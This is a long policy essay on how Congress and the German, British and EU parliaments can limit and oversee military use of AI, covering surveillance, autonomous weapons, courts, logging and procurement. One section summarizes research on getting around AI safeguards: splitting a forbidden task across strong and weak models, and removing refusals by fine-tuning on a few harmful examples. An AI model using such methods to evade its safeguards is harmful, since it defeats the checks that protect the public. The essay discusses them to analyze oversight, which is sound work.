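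The 2007 opinion treated "shocks the conscience" as a balancing test, and lawyers could do the same with "appropriate". The more urgent the mission, the less human judgment they might consider appropriate. "Mass" has no numerical threshold, and if Congress set one, such as 100 profiles a month, an office could avoid it by dividing the work among several teams. It would be simpler to require a recorded legal basis for every AI profile of a person in the United States, because then no one would have to decide when surveillance becomes "mass".

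A closed list would be more practical for weapons. It could specify the target types, areas and time limits that reviewers have approved, and anything else would need another review. Some entries would have to stay classified, but cleared inspectors and committee staff could read them.

Misuse of AI is also easier to hide than abuse of detainees. A detainee knows what interrogators did and may eventually tell someone, and the Red Cross can visit prisons, but a person profiled by an AI model will probably never find out.

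The military's AI models can also change quickly. DOD replaced Claude within months, and Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, gave agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that they could quickly adopt the newest models from several vendors. DOD can learn little about a new model from tests of the old one. A statute would therefore have to limit how AI is used, regardless of the model, and require a new test when the model changes.

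Few people are available to run the tests. Hegseth cut the test director's office from 94 people to 46 in May 2025, even before the administration proposed its deep cut to the office's budget. The Senate's AI rules would give the office much more work.

Waivers can also undo a statutory limit. The Biden guidance that Trump rescinded in June provided for independent reviewers and ways for staff to report problems. But it also gave agencies broad discretion to waive its safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *The good, bad and really weird AI provisions*. The interrogation rule applies "in any armed conflict", whereas the Senate committee's wartime clause could excuse DOD from its AI rules during one. A wartime exception makes sense for some paperwork and testing requirements, but much less sense for a ban on profiling protesters at home.

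### Why courts seldom help

A person who sues the government in federal court must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Secret surveillance makes this very difficult. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to dismiss a challenge to an Army program that collected information on civilian political activity, because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific harm. In 2013 it rejected a challenge to section 702 by the same margin because the plaintiffs, who included lawyers and journalists with foreign contacts, could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages.

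The Detainee Treatment Act did not give detainees a right to sue, but Congress could create one for AI profiling. This would help someone who learned of a breach from a leak or a notice. Since 2021, however, the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to show a concrete harm, not just a violation of a statute. Individual members of Congress usually lack standing as well.

Plaintiffs who can show harm may face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Five men sued a Boeing subsidiary, Jeppesen Dataplan, saying that it had helped the CIA fly them to countries where interrogators tortured them. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case 6–5, reasoning that a trial would risk exposing secrets. The privilege has legitimate uses, but judges often rely on the government's description of the danger.

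The state secrets privilege can also block a vendor's claim. DOD canceled the A-12 stealth aircraft in 1991, blaming the contractors for delays. The contractors responded that DOD had withheld secret technology they needed. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court held that when secrets prevent judges from deciding such a dispute, they should leave both sides as they were when the suit was filed. An AI company that accused DOD of breaking a usage limit on a classified network could likewise be left without a ruling on its claim.

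Judges are even more reluctant to examine the use of force. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to decide a suit by the owners of a Sudanese factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998, because it considered the choice of target a matter for the elected branches. Courts would give the same answer to someone injured abroad by an autonomous weapon. Anthropic did better in California because it was challenging a punishment and had public posts and lost customers as evidence. People harmed by the military's use of a model would rarely have comparable evidence.

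### Can Congress bind the commander in chief?

Bush's signing statement relied on the old objection that Congress may not direct a war because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief. The Office of Legal Counsel took this argument furthest in August 2002, when it advised that Congress could no more regulate the interrogation of enemy fighters than it could direct troop movements on a battlefield. The Justice Department withdrew that opinion in 2004.

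Signing statements are usually less dramatic. The Justice Department (2007) defended Bush's by noting that about 55 of his 126 constitutional statements objected to legislative vetoes, which the Supreme Court had already struck down. But his 2005 statement also addressed a requirement for advance notice before DOD started a special access program, a category with unusually tight secrecy. Bush answered that the president might have to act first, "especially in wartime". A president could use the same argument against a requirement to tell committees about a new AI system.

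The Constitution gives Congress power to make rules for the armed forces. Congress has used it to write the military's criminal code, which applies to soldiers even in battle. The Supreme Court enforced a wartime limit as early as 1804. During a naval conflict with France, Congress had authorized the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams's administration told captains to seize ships sailing from them too. In *Little v. Barreme*, the Court made a captain pay damages for following that order. In 2006, also in wartime, it ruled in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that President George W. Bush could not use military commissions that departed from the rules Congress had set. Justice Jackson's scale of presidential power also supports such limits, because it ranks the president's power as weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

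The objection still has some force. In 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who generally took a broad view of Congress's war powers, wrote that Congress could not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". A law forbidding an attack on a particular hill would probably go too far. A law requiring a general to get approval from Washington for every drone strike would at least invite a serious challenge.

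Most of the limits under discussion concern decisions made far from the battlefield. DOD decides years in advance whether a weapon can operate without supervision, and Congress already decides which weapons to buy. Profiling Americans at home is hardly a military campaign. Drafters would be on safer legal ground if they regulated design, testing, records and domestic use, and set general conditions for using a weapon without specifying the target or the day. A president could still issue a signing statement, but would have a weaker legal argument.

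### What a vendor can see, and what an inspector can

Since courts will rarely intervene, compliance depends on people who can see how DOD uses the models.

| Observer | What they can see | What they can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor whose model runs on DOD's network | Almost nothing after delivery | Future sales and updates | Depends on leaks or on DOD's answers |
| Vendor running its own cloud service | Requests that its filters flag, and some of what its cleared staff see | Requests that its filters recognize | Cannot see the purpose of a request or publish what it learns |
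| DOD inspector general | DOD's records and staff | Nothing directly | The secretary can block some reviews, and the president can remove the inspector |
| Congressional committee | What DOD provides, or what it obtains by subpoena | Money, nominations and future authority | Slow, and depends on the majority |

DOD complained that Anthropic had asked about the Maduro raid. Anthropic would not have needed to ask if it had been able to see how DOD used Claude.

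A vendor that keeps control of its filters can stop some requests at once, which no committee can do. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports a test of filters for dangerous weapons knowledge against 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. The filters cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and made Claude refuse only slightly more ordinary requests. The result is strong, though Anthropic was testing its own product. How much of a rule such filters could enforce depends on what the rule forbids. They would probably work less well for a limit on surveillance, because whether most surveillance requests look dangerous depends on who is asking, which is not true of requests for nerve agent instructions.

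Users can also get a forbidden task done by splitting it between models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless steps to a strong model that would have refused the whole task, and the harmful steps to a weaker model that refused less. An intelligence office has several vendors' models available, so it could do the same without intending to evade a filter.

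Customizing a model can weaken its refusals too. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful training examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened them somewhat. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and companies have improved their defenses since. But the 2025 agreements provide for refining models for military work, so a model may stop refusing requests that it refused when the vendor tested it before delivery.

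Logging has worked better. In 2021 the FBI ran about three million searches for Americans' information in section 702 data, and government reviewers who read its logs found many improper ones. The bureau then changed its software so that agents had to choose to include that data and write down a reason for looking at the results. The next year, the total fell by about 96 percent. A single investigation of foreign hackers accounted for about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches, but the rest also fell by roughly 90 percent. The software change prevented improper searches that no one would have had time to punish.

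### Designs that combine the two

Several proposals would help inspectors check compliance. The Senate committee's text would require autonomous weapons to record how they select targets. Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, wants Congress to set boundaries and DOD to adopt a doctrine on auditing and human control (ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026)). The former officials and executives who wrote to Congress in March asked for "oversight structures" for weapons and surveillance, according to Washington Technology.

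None of these proposals specifies who would read the records. Congress could require each system to log the user, the stated purpose, the source of the data and the version of the model, in a form that neither the unit nor the vendor can alter. DOD's inspector general would then review a sample of the logs. Trump fired the department's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general, so the law should give the same access to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Foreign spies would want a detailed record of what the military asks its models, so the logs should stay on the network where the work happens and leave out the models' answers unless an inspector asks for them.

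Vendor staff may notice things that logs don't record. Federal law already protects employees of defense contractors who report lawbreaking to Congress or an inspector general, but not when they work for intelligence agencies, which include the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. A separate law covers those workers and leaves enforcement largely to the executive. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act for people who work at AI companies. To be useful for classified work, such a law would also have to protect employees' security clearances, because losing a clearance, like being fired, can end a career.

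A company should also be able to refuse and lose only the business, as Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare. Representative Liccardo tried to secure this with an amendment, which was defeated. DOD's answer is that obeying the law is the government's job and does not belong in a vendor's code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*. Congress could address DOD's concern about losing a tool during an operation by requiring companies to state their limits before signing and to give several months' notice before withdrawing.

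A company's refusal would not enforce the statute by itself, because DOD could still replace the company. It would be more useful as a way to alert Congress to a possible violation. Congress could require DOD to report any refusal based on a vendor's belief that a use was illegal, sending the committees both the vendor's reasons and its own within 30 days so they could compare the two accounts.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write all or part of Directive 3000.09 into law, possibly keeping DOD's ability to waive parts of it. To keep the rules from becoming outdated, they propose an expiry date after one or two years. That would force Congress to revisit the rules, but a divided Congress might let them lapse, as it did with the phone records program in 2020 and section 702 in 2026. DOD would have little reason to help Congress renew a limit, because it would gain freedom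 if the limit lapsed, whereas agencies lose authority, at least eventually, when a surveillance power lapses. It would be safer to make the limit permanent and put the expiry date on the waivers.

The 2015 interrogation rule could be a model for keeping a permanent law current. Congress forbade the use or threat of force, and the Army writes the detailed manual within that limit. For AI, Congress could forbid profiling without legal process and unsupervised weapons outside approved conditions, and let an agency set the tests. Choosing the agency would be difficult because DOD knows the most about its weapons but also has the strongest interest in approving them. DOD's lawyers offer limited reassurance, since the Office of Senator Mark Warner published a letter in March complaining that DOD routinely sidelined them when it used lethal force in Latin America.

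The Commerce Department's small center for testing new AI models is a doubtful alternative at present. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described a request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office. The White House also did not publish its own framework for testing advanced models, which it finished in August (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and in October Democrats were still asking to see it (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026).

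Congress could give whichever agency it chooses a fixed budget and a director with a set term, and require it to publish any change to its standards 30 days before it takes effect, as the Army must do with its interrogation manual. Standards for classified weapons would need a secret annex. The committees should receive that annex on the same day as DOD, along with any legal opinion interpreting the statute.

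## Parliaments in Germany, Britain and the European Union

Congress needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to limit military use of AI by law, and in 2026 members outside the majority could not make Hegseth answer them. By contrast, the German and British governments hold office only while a majority of lawmakers supports them. The European Parliament writes many EU laws jointly with the governments of the member states.

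### The Bundestag's two votes

German forces need the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before they join an armed operation abroad. The Federal Constitutional Court derived this rule from the constitution in 1994, and a 2005 law set out the procedure. The government must state in its request the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of troops, their capabilities, the duration and the cost. Lawmakers can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, so the bargaining happens beforehand. In an emergency the government can send troops first and ask afterward. The Bundestag can call troops home at any time.

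The Bundestag also votes on large defense purchases. Under a long-standing budget rule, the defense ministry submits contracts worth more than €25 million to the budget committee before signing them. DOD's agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million, far above that threshold, and no committee of Congress voted on it.

### Arming the Heron drones

In 2018 Germany leased Heron TP drones from Israel. The aircraft could carry missiles, but the Social Democrats, the junior party in Chancellor Angela Merkel's government, agreed to the lease only if the drones were unarmed. The coalition promised a thorough legal and ethical debate before any decision on weapons. The defense ministry held public discussions in 2020 and proposed to arm the drones, mainly to protect German patrols under attack.

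That December, the Social Democrats' leaders refused to support arming the drones. Their co-chairman, Norbert Walter-Borjans, said that only a very thin line separated defending soldiers from killing by joystick, and that the public had not debated the issue enough. The party's defense spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, had favored arming the drones and resigned his post. Without Social Democratic votes the ministry had no majority, and the drones stayed unarmed.

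The Social Democrats won the 2021 election and formed a government with the Greens and the Free Democrats. The three parties agreed to allow armed drones under binding conditions. In April 2022, six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Bundestag's committees approved 140 missiles for about €150 million. The main conditions were that:

- the drones would protect troops on missions the Bundestag had approved;
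- a person would make every decision to fire;
- Germany would not use them for killings outside the law, by which the parties meant American-style targeted killing.

The ministry also planned to station the drone crews in the country where the troops were deployed, so that they would share the troops' situation instead of fighting from an office in Germany.

The 2020 refusal changed what the ministry did for about 16 months. It came from a governing party whose votes the ministry could not replace. A Republican senator who objected to Hegseth's ultimatum lacked that leverage, because an American president does not need a majority in Congress to stay in office. A war and a new coalition ended the refusal, and the conditions that replaced it were mostly political commitments, which a later coalition could drop without repealing a law.

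### Strike drones in 2026

On February 25, 2026, a day after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, the budget committee voted on buying single-use attack drones from two young German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence. Helsing's drone, the HX-2, uses AI to navigate and recognize targets when an enemy jams its signals. The company says a person stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions.

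The ministry had planned to spend about €4.4 billion, according to Militarnyi's *Bundestag Cuts Funding for Kamikaze Drones for German Army*. The committee capped spending at €2 billion, or €1 billion for each company. It approved first orders of about €269 million each under seven-year agreements (DroneXL, 2026). Orders above these caps will need a new vote, according to Security.Table's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). The ministry must first report back on the purchases so far, according to StratPost's *German MPs Approve €540M Drone Buy*.

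Grosswald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* calls this "control-by-instalment". The ministry gets its drones quickly, and lawmakers keep a veto over how many it buys. The veto has more force than a reporting deadline in an American defense bill, because the ministry needs lawmakers' approval to buy more.

The conditions in these reports cover money, reporting and renewed approval, but not how the drones may choose targets or what a crew must see before an attack. The Greens worried about the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark. IMI (2026), a German antimilitarist group, complained before the vote that the army was getting its first purpose-built attack drones with hardly any political debate. The public argument was about whether the drones worked. Germany had spent years debating a drone whose missiles a person fires, but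 it spent far less time on these, which rely more on software.

The Bundestag's vote on military deployments may not fill the gap. The drones are going first to a German brigade in Lithuania, which the government treats as a permanent posting on allied soil, not an armed operation. The Bundestag therefore has not had to approve a mandate, which might have set rules for the brigade's weapons. A mandate would have to describe the troops' capabilities, and that description would be an obvious place to limit autonomous attacks.

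The committee may soon face the same choice again. The February dpa report *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026) named the arms maker Rheinmetall as a possible third supplier, and Tassev later reported in the newspaper *junge Welt* that the ministry had asked the committee to approve Rheinmetall's drones too.

### Analysis software and the right to investigate

The main German decision on software that combines large stores of data, such as Palantir's, came from a court and concerned the police. The state of Hesse used a Palantir system to search and link police records. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the laws allowing such analysis in Hesse and Hamburg were unconstitutional. The court reasoned that linking records by computer can reveal new things about a person and is therefore a separate intrusion from collecting the data. Lawmakers must specify what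 danger justifies the analysis and limit the data and methods the police may use.

This is close to Amodei's argument about purchased data, and it goes further than American law. The ruling binds police forces, and the Bundeswehr, the German military, has far fewer tasks at home. But a German ministry that wanted to profile residents in bulk would need a law that specifically permitted the analysis. The Bundestag has less say over what Germany's allies buy. NATO acquired a version of Palantir's Maven system for its own command in 2025, and the Bundestag did not vote on the contract.

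A minority of German lawmakers also has a stronger right to investigate than a minority in Congress. The defense committee can turn itself into a committee of inquiry, which can summon witnesses and obtain files, and it must do so if a quarter of its members ask. In 2013 the opposition used this right to investigate Euro Hawk, a surveillance drone on which the ministry had spent more than €500 million before concluding that the drone could not get permission to fly in ordinary airspace. The minister, Thomas de Maizière, had to testify, and he kept his job. Members of a later inquiry into the ministry's use of consultants asked for messages from the phone of a former minister, Ursula von der Leyen, and learned that the ministry had wiped it. The quarter rule would have helped Elizabeth Warren a lot, since she got only one uninformative answer from DOD in more than three months, but it would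 not have ensured that the records she wanted still existed.

### Britain's inquiry

In Britain, the government decides whether to use force, under powers inherited from the Crown. Governments have often let the House of Commons vote first, and in 2013 David Cameron dropped plans to strike Syria after losing the vote 285 to 272. But no law requires a vote, and Theresa May joined strikes on Syria in 2018 without one. Parliament approves defense spending in large totals and does not vote on individual contracts. When the Ministry of Defence gave Palantir a contract worth about £240 million without competition in December 2025, members of Parliament could question ministers about it but not block it.

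Parliament's main tool is therefore the committee inquiry. In January 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected upper house, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems, chaired by Lord Lisvane, a former clerk of the House of Commons. In its report of December 1, 2023, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee asked the government, among other things, to strengthen Parliament's role in decisions on autonomous weapons, according to a UK Parliament notice.

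British governments customarily answer each recommendation of a committee in writing. The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) appeared within three months:

| What the Lords committee asked for | What the government answered |
|---|---|
| Adopt definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Build meaningful human control into every AI-enabled autonomous weapon it deploys | Agreed, but said the form of control depends on the context |
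| Show Parliament that legal reviews work for weapons that keep learning after deployment, and set thresholds for a new review | Said a material change would justify a new review, but gave no thresholds |
| Publish yearly spending on military AI | Said AI is too mixed into other programs to count, but that it was looking for a better method |
| Lead an effort to prohibit AI in nuclear command | Repeated its promise of human political control over nuclear weapons |
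| Publish the minutes and membership of its AI ethics panel | Agreed |
| Give Parliament the time and information to examine its policy | Promised to share secret matters through "appropriate mechanisms" |

The government gave two reasons for refusing the definitions. It feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, which it called a threat to British defense interests while Russia was fighting in Ukraine. It also argued that the committee's wording described what a system could do, so a ban based on it might cover weapons that never act autonomously in practice. The second reason is a good one, since autonomy may be only a software setting, but it is a reason to write a better definition. The United States has had an official definition since 2012 and has continued to develop autonomous weapons.

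The government's promise of meaningful human control is hard to test without a definition. The government says the right amount of control depends on the purpose, the surroundings and the threat, and that a fast air-defense system may warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a city. That is sensible engineering, but it leaves the ministry to decide in each case whether it has kept the promise, much as the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does for DOD.

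The Lords debated the report on April 19, 2024, on a motion that the House "takes note" of it (Parallel Parliament, *Friday 19th April 2024*, 2024). Such a motion does not commit the government to anything. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* thought the government's reply only confirmed the course ministers had already chosen. The ministry published its internal rules on dependable AI in November 2024, after promising them for early that year, but it had begun that work before the committee reported.

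The committee deserves more credit for putting on record the government's position on definitions, human control and legal reviews. Anyone can now quote that position, and a later committee can ask whether the ministry kept to it.

In its January 2025 report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, the Commons Defence Committee found a gap between the ministry's ambitions for AI and what it had achieved. The committee wanted the ministry to work more easily with smaller technology firms, but dealt much less with what a supplier may refuse to do. Parliament has a regular opportunity to legislate because the law that governs military discipline expires unless Parliament renews it by passing an act every five years. A majority could add a limit on AI to that act, but the government normally controls the majority.

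### How the European Parliament got a ban on funding

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI across most of the economy but excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. According to Finabel (2026), a research organization of European armies, the exclusion is based on the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state, and the drafters considered international law a better place for rules on lethal force. The act still covers a system with both civilian and military uses when it is sold or used for civilian purposes.

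In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a European Defence Fund to pay for joint weapons research and development. The law creating the fund needed the European Parliament's agreement, which gave Parliament a say in what the fund could pay for. The Commission's draft mentioned weapons built for lethal strikes without any human control only in its preamble. It left their eligibility to "developments in international law", so in practice they could get money until states agreed on a treaty.

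That September, Parliament had already passed a non-binding resolution calling for an international ban on such weapons. The fund gave it bargaining power. Constanze Krehl, a German Social Democrat, proposed adding that the weapons "should be excluded from Union funding", according to Parltrack's *150 Amendments of Constanze KREHL related to 2018/0254(COD)*. On December 12, Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 337 votes to 178, with 109 abstentions. Socialists and Greens also wanted to let the Commission stop a project on ethical grounds after approving it, according to Agence Europe's *European Defence Fund, European Parliament ready for negotiations with Council*.

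Negotiators from Parliament and the member states reached a partial agreement, which Parliament approved on April 17, 2019, according to the European Parliament's *Proposal for a Regulation establishing the European Defence Fund*. The final law followed in April 2021, with all 27 governments voting for it. Turek's *The European Defence Fund* (2024) compares the first and final wording. Parliament's first version covered any such weapon that chose and attacked individual targets without "meaningful human control". The enacted clause covers only weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over those decisions "when carrying out strikes against humans".

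Both changes narrowed the ban. A weapon that can work with or without human control still offers the "possibility" of control, so drones that choose their own targets after an enemy jams the radio link would probably qualify for money. The words "against humans" could allow funding for a weapon that targets tanks, although tanks have crews. The clause also exempts early warning systems and defensive countermeasures, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

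Turek, a lawyer at the European Parliament who writes in a personal capacity, thinks the clause still matters because governments that had called "meaningful human control" unworkable in treaty talks accepted it as a legal test. This is a fair point about the wording, but their acceptance is weaker evidence of what they would accept for their own armies, because the clause applies only to EU funding and a member state can develop the same weapon with its own budget.

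Under *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), companies assess the ethics of their own proposals to the European Defence Fund, and the Commission screens the proposals with help from independent experts before the fund pays. Companies state on the forms which functions will be autonomous and whether AI could make the weapon indiscriminate. The Commission must reject a proposal it finds ethically unacceptable. But the EU does not own the weapons that result, and its institutions cannot check how an army uses them.

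### What happened to the clause

| Law | EU money | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| European Defence Fund, 2021 | €9.5 billion for research and development through 2027 | Lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control in strikes against humans, with exceptions for early warning and defensive countermeasures |
| Joint purchasing law, 2023 | €300 million through 2025 | The same weapons, without the two exceptions |
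| European Defence Industry Programme, 2025 | €1.2 billion, plus €300 million for Ukraine, through 2027 | Lethal autonomous systems outside "a responsible chain of human command and control", or that cannot comply with the law of war |

The European Union's 2023 law kept the 2021 test of whether a person could control a weapon's choice of targets and, on paper, made it slightly stricter. The 2025 law, in the text published by the Council of the EU, replaced it with a test of who is responsible for the weapon. The new wording might permit weapons that the old wording excluded, because a commander who launches a weapon that then finds and attacks people by itself still belongs to a chain of command. The new wording is broader in one respect, because it does not depend on the target being human.

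The European Parliament had no vote on the largest of the new programs, up to €150 billion in defense loans that the member states approved in May 2025 under an emergency procedure. It therefore could not bargain for a clause, and it challenged the choice of procedure in court.

The Defence Fund ends in 2027. The Commission has proposed to replace it and several other programs with a European Competitiveness Fund, which would run from 2028 to 2034. The general rules in the proposal, which the Austrian Parliament has posted, exclude activities that are illegal or that others already fully finance. They do not mention autonomous weapons, so the ban would disappear unless the fund's defense rules or the yearly work programs restored it. The European Parliament (2026) published its industry committee's draft changes to the proposal on April 20. As in 2018, the EU cannot spend the money without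 Parliament's agreement.

The EU funding laws also address limits that suppliers set, but only if the suppliers are foreign. Products bought under the 2023 law generally had to be free of restrictions by outside countries or companies on a member state's ability to use them. The drafters were probably thinking of American export controls, but the wording could also disqualify a drone that ran on Claude under Anthropic's two red lines. The rule would not apply if a French or German company imposed the same limits.

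### Could the Anthropic dispute happen in Europe?

No German or British ministry or EU institution seems to have had a dispute with an AI supplier as public as DOD's with Anthropic. This is weak evidence that governments and suppliers agree, because companies usually turn down contract clauses in private. DOD's dispute became famous because officials announced it on social media. Europe's best-known military AI firms, such as Helsing, also set out to sell weapons, so they have less reason to object to them.

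The AI Act does not cover military use, and a European company that refused such use would have only its contract to rely on. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, concludes from this that "Europe cannot have this argument at all". That does not follow, because the argument took place in the United States even though Anthropic also had only its contract and no American regulator could have settled the matter. Anthropic won in California with a claim about free speech and fair procedure that did not depend on AI law.

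In Germany, such a dispute would probably reach lawmakers sooner. The ministry would have to show the budget committee a contract of that size before signing it, and a coalition party could ask which uses the supplier had excluded. But if the ministry later demanded looser terms at no extra cost, it might not need to return to the committee.

### Compared with Congress

| Legislature | Effect on the executive | Durability | Verification by outsiders |
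|---|---|---|---|
| Bundestag | Kept drones unarmed until 2022 and cut the 2026 strike-drone plan by more than half | The refusal lasted 16 months, and the spending caps hold until the committee raises them | The committee sees large contracts before signature, and a quarter of the defense committee can force an inquiry |
| British Parliament | Little visible change | The report binds nobody | Written answers, with the ministry deciding which secrets to share |
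| European Parliament | Kept EU money from some weapons, but not national money | Weaker wording in 2025, and the Defence Fund ends in 2027 | Experts screen projects before funding, but nobody checks use |
| Congress | None on the 2026 dispute | Statutes can last, but funding bans need yearly renewal | Subpoenas for the majority, and GAO reviews for either party |

Of the three parliaments, the Bundestag has the most effect, mainly because it votes before the ministry signs contracts. Congress could not simply copy this arrangement, because *Chadha* rules out a binding veto for one committee. But the armed services and appropriations committees could informally insist, as with the Boeing tanker lease, that DOD show them the usage limits in any large AI agreement before signing it.

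Congress is better placed than these parliaments to set a lasting limit. Neither the Bundestag nor the British Parliament has passed a statute on autonomous weapons, and the European Parliament's clause covers only what the EU funds. If Congress enacted the Senate committee's rules without their wartime clause, the rules would bind the whole American military until a later Congress repealed them.
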